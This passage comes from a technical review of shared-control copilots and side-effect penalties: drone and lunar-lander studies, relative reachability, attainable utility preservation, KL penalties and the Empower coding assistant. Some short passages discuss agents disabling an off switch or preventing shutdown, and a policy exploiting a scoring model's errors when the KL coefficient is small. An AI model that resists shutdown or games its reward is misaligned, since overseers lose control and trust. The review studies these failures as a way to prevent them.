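Suppose the copilot takes a share α of the control to help with one of two goals, and has a probability p of having chosen the right one. Its assistance is worth 4α if the choice is right and −4α if it is wrong, and the penalty for intervening is 2α² either way. The expected benefit is 4(2p − 1)α − 2α², which is largest at α = 2p − 1 when p is at least a half. The copilot should therefore take 80% of the control when p is 0.9 and 20% when p is 0.6. If a narrow passage makes assistance worth an extra α whichever goal is right, the best share at p = 0.6 rises to 45%.

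The proof also assumes that as a copilot becomes more certain, it becomes more certain of the true goal, but it can become sure of the wrong one. On 194 recorded cursor paths, BRACE's estimator was 74.6% accurate a quarter of the way along the path and 98.7% accurate three-quarters of the way. Committing fully to the most likely goal at the quarter-way point would have been a mistake about one time in four.

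Uncertainty about the goal matters less when every goal requires the same correction. If a drone is about to hit a wall, turning it away helps wherever the pilot is going. The fourth assumption fails here because assistance is equally valuable for every goal, so the copilot has no reason to withhold it.

### The smallest safe correction

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, designed a copilot that makes only corrections of this kind. The copilot adds its own command to the person's:

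a = a_human + a_copilot

Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise the average size of a_copilot, subject to J > d

Here J is the expected return on a safety reward and d is the minimum the designer sets for it. The safety reward penalises crashing and flying out of bounds and encourages slow, level flight, but it doesn't include the pilot's goal. A multiplier on the constraint rises when J is below d. Schaff and Walter minimise the correction because a copilot could otherwise avoid every collision by cancelling the pilot's commands and keeping the vehicle still.

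This penalty depends on how much the copilot changes the person's command, whereas BRACE's depends on the copilot's share of control. In the earlier steering example, blending at α = 0.3 changed the command by 9 degrees. If the person and the copilot had given the same command, blending would not have changed it. BRACE's α² term subtracts 0.135 points in either case.

Schaff and Walter tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a floating target. They trained a separate copilot with each of three simulated pilots. The laggy pilot repeated its previous command 80% of the time, the noisy pilot gave a random command half the time, and the imitation pilot copied recordings of 14 novices. Over 1,000 episodes for each combination, pilots flying alone and with the copilot trained on their own type had these results:

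| Pilot | Copilot | Reached the target | Crashed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | None | 67.6% | 23.4% | 9.0% |
| Laggy | Trained with the laggy pilot | 6.0% | 0.8% | 93.2% |
| Noisy | None | 77.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |
| Noisy | Trained with the noisy pilot | 91.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Imitation | None | 1.8% | 90.0% | 8.2% |
| Imitation | Trained with the imitation pilot | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

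The noisy pilot crashed less and succeeded more with its copilot. The laggy pilot's copilot almost eliminated both crashes and successes. The average reward still rose from −24 to −0.3, apparently because a crash lowers the score much more than reaching the target raises it.

Minimising corrections therefore does not guarantee small ones. The copilot looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy the floor, but if the floor requires slow, level flight and the pilot is erratic, those corrections may leave the pilot unable to reach anything. Setting d too high can produce the same overriding as putting too large a weight on a stability bonus. People who flew the drone with one of these copilots noticed that it often overrode them to stabilise the craft.

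The training pilot can matter as much as the formula. In Lunar Lander, a copilot trained with the noisy pilot raised the laggy pilot's success rate from 38.9% to 82.8%, while one trained with the laggy pilot raised it only to 55.2%. Schaff and Walter suspect that the noisy pilot exposed the copilot to a wider variety of situations.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a side-effect penalty from the task reward r:

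total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

The weight is β, s is the current state, and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend, so there are four possible states. Breaking the first vase makes two states unreachable: both vases intact, and only the second broken. The deviation from the original room is then 2/4. Breaking the second vase as well raises it to 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so breaking the second vase adds no penalty.

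The weight must be high enough to deter incidental damage but low enough to permit damage the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase to take a short cut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. If each breakage has a deviation of 0.5, the short cut saves 1 point and the omelette is worth 50, then β must be above 2 to protect the vase and below 100 to allow the omelette. The range is wide because the short cut saves so little. If it saved 40 points, β would have to be between 80 and 100.

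Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each of their grid environments and reported the best result. Their experiments show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight, but not how sensitive it is to that choice. They chose the weight using a hidden score of how well the agent did what the designer really wanted, and a designer would not normally have such a score. In one grid, where an agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner, the cruder measure failed at every weight.

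The choice of baseline can make a penalty harmful. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent penalised for relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would be unreachable once the person ate it. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. A copilot with this baseline would have an incentive to stop its user from doing anything irreversible, including landing.

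Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem, which is that the agent may undo its own work. In one grid environment, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. They warn that doing nothing is not always a safe comparison, since a car on a winding road would crash if the agent driving it did nothing. For a copilot, the natural equivalent of doing nothing is passing on the person's command unchanged.

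Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a fall in the agent's own empowerment. This penalty could miss some damage, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. If the agent destroyed a vase and gained access to as many new states as it lost, its empowerment would be unchanged.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It then penalises each action for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

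penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary function i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one function and 6 on another after doing nothing, but 4 and 7 after pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, or about 0.44 after dividing by 16, the sum of the two values for doing nothing. At λ = 0.67, the default in the paper, the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.29 points, while reaching the goal earns 1.

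The penalty counts increases as well as decreases to discourage the agent from preventing shutdown. An agent that stops people from switching it off can get more reward from nearly every auxiliary function, so it could do this without penalty if only decreases counted.

As λ fell in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent began to push the crate into the corner. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary function. The penalty before scaling then equals the sum it is divided by, so the scaled penalty is λ and the net reward for reaching a goal worth 1 point is 1 − λ. This is another form of stalling, because the penalty treats finishing the task as the largest possible side effect. Dividing by the sum makes the threshold independent of the auxiliary functions' units, but the threshold still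 depends on the task reward and would be 50 if the goal were worth 50 points.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and reducing it until the agent does its job. This lowers the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough, because the designer sees the harmless failures of an overly cautious agent first.

This procedure cannot correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. In one grid, the agent shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off switch, which it was supposed to leave alone. The basic version compared outcomes only one step ahead, so disabling the switch appeared to change very little. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then it also stopped reaching goals in grids where it should have reached them. A version that simulated nine steps before comparing outcomes behaved correctly in all five grids at λ = 0.67.

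### Larger environments and automatic adjustment

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of games in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells. The agent could also destroy green cells without affecting its task reward, and the researchers counted this damage as a side effect. They used one auxiliary reward function, learned from the agent's random exploration, and no longer divided the penalty by the total.

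With a small weight, the penalty sometimes increased the task reward. In a game where yellow cells appeared at random, the penalised agent earned 111% of the task reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. In a game with more green cells to avoid, it earned less reward than the unpenalised agent and still caused 63% of the side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may help the agent learn, as a shaping reward would.

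They also tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 in one of the easier games. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving entirely, so in this game a tenfold increase from a weight that worked well was enough to cause inaction.

In SafeLife, λ rose from 0.001 to its final value over the course of training. This is consistent with the advice to start high, which applies to choosing among trained agents before deployment. Raising the weight during training gives the agent time to learn the task before the penalty becomes large. The agent can still do damage while it learns, so this schedule suits a simulator better than a real room.

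The advice is also harder to follow in shared control. A copilot with a heavy intervention penalty leaves the person to fly alone, which may end in a crash. A designer would do better to start the empowerment bonus at zero and raise it, because a heavy bonus may lead the copilot to override the person from the start.

More recent work adjusts the weight automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ, and they update it after every action:

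λ ← λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise. The target is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises the weight λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The method guarantees the long-run rate of harm only if a sufficiently cautious agent does no harm. A copilot that leaves a struggling pilot alone would not meet that condition. Also, λ rises only after some harm has happened.

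### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models often use a penalty of another kind. They begin with a model that already writes acceptable text, called the reference policy, and train it further on a reward such as a score from a second model that rates answers. To keep the new policy π close to the reference, they can subtract a penalty from the reward for each answer y:

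score(y) = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The penalty is positive when the new policy gives the answer more probability than the reference did. Its average over the new policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is the KL coefficient. The policy with the highest average score has an exact form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

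Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time. One time in a million, it produces nonsense that happens to exploit an error in the scoring model. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy at each coefficient is then:

| KL coefficient β | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | less than 0.001% |
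| 0.2 | 6% | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | less than 0.1% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

When the coefficient β is large, the model learns almost nothing from the reward. Making β small lets the model learn everything in the reward, including its errors. The probabilities change smoothly with β because the KL penalty, like BRACE's α² term, grows faster the further the policy moves. Even so, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of nonsense more than a hundredfold.

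The penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the reference policy. An answer that the reference never gives has zero probability at every coefficient, however good the answer is. In shared control, a designer could use the person's own behaviour as the reference, making the KL term an intervention penalty. A large coefficient would then preserve the person's mistakes along with their choices.

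### Too much help or too little

At a very large weight, an intervention penalty keeps the copilot from ever intervening, so the person performs as they would alone, and a designer can measure that performance before training a copilot. A stability reward has no such predictable limit, and the laggy drone pilot's results show that weighting it heavily can leave the user far worse off than having no copilot.

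As the penalty for intervening rises, the copilot first stops helping when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a lander earns 100 points for landing and loses 100 for crashing, and a rescue requires the copilot to override the player for 20 steps, with a penalty of w points per step. If the player would otherwise crash with probability p, the rescue gains 200p points on average and loses 20w in penalties. At w = 2, the copilot intervenes only when the chance of a crash is above 20%, and at w = 10 it never intervenes.

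The same penalty could offset an empowerment bonus. In the earlier undiscounted example, hovering scores 600 points more than landing at c = 1. If the player commands a descent at each of the 800 extra steps and the copilot has to override every command, landing scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.75 points per override.

If the player presses "descend" only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed 3 points per override. At that weight, the copilot would also decline the 20-step rescue unless the chance of a crash was above 30%. If the player gives up trying to land, the total penalty for hovering falls further, because the copilot has fewer commands to override.

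## Studies with human users

Studies with human users collect ratings as well as measuring performance. Researchers can use simulated pilots to measure how often a craft lands, but only people can report whether they felt in control of it. A copilot can improve performance and still be rated poorly, or be rated well without improving performance.

### Playing with and without the empowerment bonus

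Du and colleagues asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with two copilots. One had trained with the empowerment bonus at a weight of 0.001, the best value in simulation, and the other without the bonus. After 25 practice episodes, each person played 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how they differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first so that practice would not favour either. Both copilots had trained for 500 episodes with the simulated Laggy pilot, and they kept training while the person played.

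People landed in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The simulated Laggy pilot had landed about equally often with and without the bonus, so its results would not have predicted people's improvement well. Du and colleagues do not report a landing rate for unassisted play, so their results don't establish how much either copilot helped compared with flying alone.

The bonus may also have reduced the differences between players. Their landing rates had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points without it and 7 with it. If all players were equally likely to land, chance alone over 50 flights would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points at the 17% landing rate without the bonus and 7 points at the 33% rate with it. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the variation with the bonus, which suggests that skill mattered less once the copilot steadied the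 craft.

Participants also rated each copilot on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot gave too little help | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot gave too much help | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
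| The copilot improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

All seven average ratings were better with the bonus, but the more questions a survey includes, the more likely it is that at least one shows a difference by chance. Du and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by about seven, after which only the rating for making the task easier remained significant. Because the correction is strict and 20 people may be too few to detect a modest effect, the study leaves open whether the bonus made people feel more in control.

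Even with the bonus, the average rating for overriding useful commands was slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Participants' comments suggest this was because the copilot with the bonus left them less control of the side thrusters as it steadied and slowed the craft, though most of them could work with that. The copilot without the bonus was less consistent, and sometimes took over and flew away from the landing site. That the copilot with the bonus still overrode users is consistent with AvE's proxy, which does not penalise overriding.

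When participants compared the copilots directly, they most often chose the strongest possible preference for the one with the bonus. The average rating was only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2, so some participants must have preferred the other.

One reviewer doubted that the copilots learned anything from 50 episodes with a person after 500 with a simulated pilot. Participants agreed that both copilots improved over time, but they may have been noticing their own improvement. The reviewer suggested including a copilot that stopped learning after the simulated training, which would have let Du and colleagues separate the copilots' improvement from the participants'.

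### Too much stabilising without an empowerment bonus

People had complained about overactive stabilising before AvE. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues had 12 people each play 30 episodes of Lunar Lander alone and 30 with a copilot. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Participants and copilot together landed more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often.

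Participants found that the copilot helped them avoid crashes, but that it was somewhat inconsistent and stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. Its reward penalised speed and tilt but included no empowerment bonus. Adding one may reward steadiness twice, so the right weight for the bonus depends on what the rest of the reward encourages.

To make the game playable, Reddy and colleagues strengthened the lander's legs and chose a tolerance of 0.6 by hand to suit the average player. They also set the tolerance to 0 whenever the player pressed nothing, so the copilot flew by itself. A player who wanted the engines off had to press a separate key. The player's control therefore depended on how often they pressed a key, as well as on what the copilot had learned.

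### How assistance affects the sense of agency

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how different levels of assistance feel to users. They asked 24 people to use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The arm moved only when the person moved the joystick, and the person set its speed. The assistance level α, from 0 to 1, determined how much of the arm's direction came from the robot, which steered straight for the can. The robot did not have to infer the goal, so it never helped with the wrong one.

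Each person made five pairs of attempts. The second attempt in each pair used an assistance level, α, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the first used a level that differed from it by up to 0.4. Participants said which attempt had more assistance, then rated their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, during the second. One statement they rated was that the arm moved as if obeying their will. People could usually detect a difference in α of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

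As assistance increased, ratings fell on all four statements about agency, and the arm took shorter paths. Statistical tests suggested that agency changed mostly across the middle levels of assistance and differed less among very low levels or among very high ones.

Across all attempts, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (r = 0.52). The calculation treats five attempts by the same person as if five different people had made them, so it overstates how much evidence there is. On some attempts with a high assistance level, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average agency rating was still above neutral, so feeling in control does not necessarily require a much longer path.

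Collier and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose someone pushes the joystick forward while the robot's own command is to move left at the same speed. At α = 0.25, the arm moves about 18 degrees to the left of the person's command. The angle is 45 degrees at α = 0.5 and about 72 degrees at α = 0.75. If both commands are forward, the angle is zero at every α. In the experiment, larger average angles were associated with a weaker sense of agency.

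A designer could penalise the disagreement angle during training, much as Schaff and Walter penalise the size of a correction. The copilot would then receive no penalty for helping someone who was already steering in the right direction. But Collier and colleagues expect the angle to reflect only one part of the sense of agency, the immediate feeling of control, and not the considered judgement about who caused an outcome.

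Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, kept the person's command whenever it was safe. Before the system runs, they calculate a set of states from which the controller can always keep it safe despite limited disturbances. At each step, the controller then makes the smallest change to the person's command that keeps the system inside that set:

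minimise ½ (u − u_human)ᵀ Q (u − u_human)

Here u is the command the system executes, and the matrix Q determines how much a change to each part of the command counts. The designer need not weigh safety against intervention because every permitted command must be safe. In a study with 66 people in a simulated environment, Chaubey and colleagues report better performance, lower workload, more trust and greater perceived control. So assistance that leaves safe commands alone need not make people feel less in control. But this controller requires a model of the system and its hazards, and it does not help someone who is flying safely but badly.

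### Taking over for a limited time

In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied when assistance began rather than how strong it was. Thirty people, in three groups of 10, used a pair of handles to control two robot arms. The first group had no assistance. In the second, the position of the arms and objects triggered assistance. In the third, assistance began when a program judged from the person's face, pulse and movements that they had been stressed, frustrated, tired or sad for at least a second. In both assisted groups, the robot guided one arm to an object and then returned control of it to the person, who controlled the other arm throughout.

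The group without help rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for the group with assistance triggered by position and 7.4 for the group with assistance triggered by emotion. But the emotion-triggered group completed the least of the hardest task, putting test tubes into a rack. They completed 40% of it on average, compared with 57% for the position-triggered group and 53% for the group without help.

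One possible reason is that "control" can mean different things. All three groups gave similar ratings, between 6.3 and 6.6, for how directly the arms responded to their steering, but differed more in their ratings of overall control and mastery of the task. People may feel they are managing a task well even when a robot does part of it. In Collier's experiment, by contrast, the robot altered the direction of commands as people gave them, and the questions were about who was moving the arm.

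With only 10 people in each group and no significance tests on these ratings, the differences could also be due to chance. The emotion-detection program's output matched participants' own descriptions only 26% of the time, so it is unclear how often help arrived when people were struggling.

### Letting people set the assistance level

If people differ in how much help they want, a designer could let each person choose. Collier and colleagues gave the same 24 participants a dial they could turn at any time to set α from 0 to 1. Each person made eight recorded attempts, four to grasp a water bottle and four to lift a golf ball off a tee. The researchers told them that speed did not matter.

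The average assistance level was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 attempts, around 1 (full assistance) in 20.3%, and exactly 0 (no assistance) in 4.7%. People therefore chose full assistance more often than none, even though it had reduced people's sense of agency, or how responsible they felt for the arm's movement, in the first part of the study.

The popularity of 0.5 is hard to interpret because the dial started there. Collier and colleagues chose the midpoint to avoid favouring either extreme, but acknowledge that it may have biased people towards the middle. Participants did not move the dial in two-thirds of attempts, and moved it only once in nearly all the rest. In only 15.6% of attempts did they make a change large enough for most people to notice. The researchers suspect that using the dial during a task took too much attention.

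The cursor study in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* compared a level people set themselves with automatic assistance. It asked 12 people to steer a cursor around obstacles to a target with a game controller. Each person tried five conditions, which included BRACE and two earlier copilots, for a total of 4,320 trials:

| Assistance | Success rate | Average time | Path efficiency |
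|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| Level set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| Copilot based on Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

People who set the level of assistance themselves did much better than they did without assistance. They were also faster and took more direct paths than with either of the earlier copilots, but they failed more often, and nearly eight times as often as with BRACE. BRACE could adjust the level continuously, using an average of 0.28 at the start of a trial and 0.74 once the goal was clearer. To do the same, a person would have had to adjust it several times in a few seconds while steering.

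None of the five conditions used a constant level of assistance such as 0.5, so the study cannot show whether people benefited from choosing the level or simply from having some assistance.

Participants also rated BRACE highest overall on qualities such as ease of use and confidence, though a few still preferred to steer without help. The paper attributes much of the satisfaction to a display that showed BRACE's estimate of the person's target and how much help it was giving. IDA, which intervenes only when it estimates that its own action is better, scored well on confidence despite its lower success rate. People may value predictability in assistance as well as performance.

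Collier and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot for three weeks, with either manual control or full automation. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another study they cite, people could customise how the system combined their commands with the robot's. Participants chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did.

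People also express this preference when using office and design software. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared an assistant that automated whole tasks with one that gave step-by-step guidance and let users automate the steps they chose. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the guided assistant in a spreadsheet program, and 16 did in a design program. Choosing what to delegate one step at a time may be easier than using a dial, which the person has to adjust while steering.

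### How people adapt to a copilot

The choice of weight can also change how people behave. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper wondered how seeing an aggressive copilot take over and crash might affect someone's later play. A player who has learned that steering is useless may stop trying, even with a better copilot. Varying the order of the copilots balances practice effects but does not rule out this carry-over. Comparing only the first copilot each person used would avoid it, but with half as much data.

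Reddy and colleagues observed four participants adapting as they flew a real drone. Each participant had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. As in the lander study, it took over when the person pressed nothing, but it carried out every command unchanged.

People flying alone gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they first turned the camera towards the object, then let the copilot fly to the pad. Each of the four participants landed successfully more often with the copilot than the copilot did alone, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

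A bonus based on effective empowerment suits this behaviour poorly, because it falls to zero once the person stops giving commands. The copilot would then earn less even though the person chose this arrangement and it worked well. A measure of influence needs to distinguish a person who has handed over control from one whose commands the copilot ignores.

People may also lose skills or fail to develop them. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, point out that learners can mistake a copilot's corrections for their own success. In Lunar Lander with simulated learners, they used an assistance level of 0.1. Higher levels did not improve performance with the copilot and made the learners worse without it.

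Their own copilot considers several short sequences of actions and scores each one as:

score = w1 × average learnability + w2 × task reward

Learnability is an auxiliary term that estimates how much a person could improve in a state. It is based on the difference between the reward they would earn with assistance and without it. Suppose a learner would earn 80 points with help and 20 without it from one state, but 80 with help and 75 without it from an easier state. The copilot guides them towards the first state, where the difference is 60 points instead of 5. The difference is also small in a state that is too hard even with help.

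The copilot then reduces its assistance where learnability is high:

α′ = α × (1 − learnability)

With learnability scaled between 0 and 1, a usual assistance level of 0.4 falls to 0.1 in a state where learnability is 0.75. The person can then see the effects of their own actions. As they improve, the difference between assisted and unassisted performance shrinks, and so does the learnability bonus, unlike an empowerment bonus. But w1 still has to be chosen, because a large value could keep a learner in difficult situations and worsen task performance.

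Srivastava and colleagues tested the method with 60 people practising either racing or parallel parking in a driving simulator. They report up to seven times as much improvement in unassisted skill as with ordinary blending, and half as many collisions as when people practised alone. The sevenfold figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and it may be large because people improved very little with blending. Even so, how well people perform with a copilot does not necessarily show how well they would perform without it. The ratings and landing rates in AvE's study do not measure unassisted skill after using the copilot, because participants did not return to flying alone.

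Assistance can also look worse at first, while people are adapting to it. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people rated the mental workload of the first task at 4.3 out of 10 without help, but at 5.9 and 6.2 in the two assisted groups. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of learning to work with the robot. Participants concentrated so hard on the camera view that they missed messages announcing assistance, and some briefly fought the robot for control. A short study may therefore underestimate a copilot that people would get used to, or miss a loss of skill that takes weeks to appear.

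### Weights that people have not tried

Du and colleagues tested only one positive weight with human users, and none of the other studies discussed here appears to have compared several weights on an auxiliary term. Collier and colleagues compared five assistance levels, but these changed each command directly. Changing a reward weight can make a copilot learn a different strategy, such as hovering, so even if users lose agency gradually as the assistance level α rises, they may not lose it gradually as the weight rises.

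These studies also don't show whether people would choose the weight that gives the most landings. Du and colleagues picked 0.001 from simulated results, but some players might prefer a smaller weight that left them more control of the side thrusters, even if they crashed more often. Others might accept a larger one. Asking people to rate several copilots with different weights would show how much task performance they were willing to give up.

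Such a study would be practical in Lunar Lander. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so 50 episodes at one weight would take at most about 17 minutes. Each participant could try five weights in less than an hour and a half of flying, spread over several sessions to limit fatigue. Besides landings and ratings, the researchers could record the time in the air and the share of commands the copilot overrode. They could also test each participant without a copilot before and after the assisted flights.

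The choice of participants would matter too. The average age was 25 in AvE's study and 24 in Reddy's, and over half of Collier's participants were between 18 and 24. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to disabled people, who may experience agency differently and are among the main intended users of assistive robots. A weight that suits a young person playing a game for an hour could be wrong for someone who depends on a robot arm every day.

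## Coding assistants that leave decisions to the user

A coding assistant suggests text while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The assistant cannot override the programmer, but it can do a different kind of harm by suggesting too much. A long suggestion may start well and then build in a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues designed a training method, Empower, to make assistants stop before they make such an assumption. Empower uses a threshold to determine how much the assistant does for the user, and has no task reward or weighted sum.

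### How Empower decides where to stop

Empower learns from finished programs. It prepares each training example as follows:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it.
3. Add tokens one at a time, multiplying their probabilities.
4. Keep the longest continuation whose negative log-likelihood is below the threshold η.
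5. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation when it sees the program up to the cut.

In symbols, the length of the continuation is:

i* = the largest i for which −log2 π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the language model that estimates the probabilities. Ellis and colleagues used the assistant as it was before training for π̂, and did not show it the problem the program was meant to solve.

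Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in range(" and the rest of the program continues with these tokens:

| Next token | Probability | Likelihood so far | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| ) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| : | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| total | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.95 |
| += | 0.80 | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| price | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.27 |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the line and stop, because the programmer next has to decide what the loop does. With η = 4, the assistant also learns to guess that the loop adds something to a total, but not to guess what the loop adds.

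The likelihood of the whole continuation must be above 2^(−η), which is about 0.80 at η = 0.32 and about 0.06 at η = 4. These figures use base 2, following Ellis and colleagues' explanation. If their software used natural logarithms, as machine-learning software usually does, the thresholds would be about 0.73 and 0.02.

### A threshold in place of a weight

The threshold η can be read as the number of bits of choice the assistant may take from the user. At η = 4, the assistant could make three choices between two equally likely options, each worth 1 bit, while at η = 0.32 it could not make even one. A larger η gives the user more help and less control, whereas a larger c_emp in AvE gives more weight to the user's control. As η approaches zero, the assistant suggests nothing, much like a copilot with a very heavy intervention penalty. If η is very large, the assistant learns to write the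 rest of the program.

Empower selects the longest continuation that stays within a limit set by η, so η works more like a floor on empowerment than like a weight. There is no task reward whose units could change the meaning of η, but it does depend on the model that estimates the probabilities. More code is predictable with a better model, so the same η would allow longer suggestions.

The assistant also gets no bonus for stalling, because it learns by imitating selected pieces of text. However, the method may select the wrong pieces. Because the bits add up across tokens, even very predictable text eventually reaches the threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a threshold of 0.32 bits allows 22 tokens and a threshold of 4 bits allows 275. An assistant with the lower threshold might therefore stop partway through a long stretch of routine code, where the user has no real choice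 to make.

### The link to effective empowerment

Ellis and colleagues connect the method to effective empowerment, the influence people have under the policies they actually follow. For a programmer's next token A and the later text F, the mutual information at a given point in the program is:

I(A; F) = H(A) − H(A | F) ≤ H(A)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the next token. If a model can predict the token almost perfectly, H(A) is close to zero, and the programmer's choice of that token can have almost no influence on what follows. The assistant can then type it with little loss of control for the programmer.

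A high-entropy choice doesn't necessarily give the user much empowerment, because the entropy H(A) is only an upper bound on empowerment. If a programmer picks between the variable names "i" and "idx" at random, the choice has 1 bit of entropy, but the program does the same thing either way. Empower still leaves this decision to the user.

The estimate of H(A) is also rough. Entropy is an average over all the tokens a programmer might write, but Empower uses only the one in the training program. If the next token is "n" nine times in ten and "m" otherwise, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits when the program contains "n", which is lower than the quantity it was meant to bound, and 3.32 bits when it contains "m". Such errors tend to average out over many examples, but they can misplace the stopping point in any one of them.

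### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on 4,138 problems from a programming-contest site, each with one attempted solution. They tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, simulated the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens, unless it decided the program was finished.

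All the Empower assistants in these tests used η = 0.32. Ellis and colleagues compared them with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to suggest the next 10 or 20 tokens wherever those happened to end. These are the results for the assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a final column for a combined score that also counts the programmer's effort:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted | Discounted pass rate |
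|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 0.150 |
| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 0.057 |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% | 0.053 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 0.057 |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% | 0.055 |

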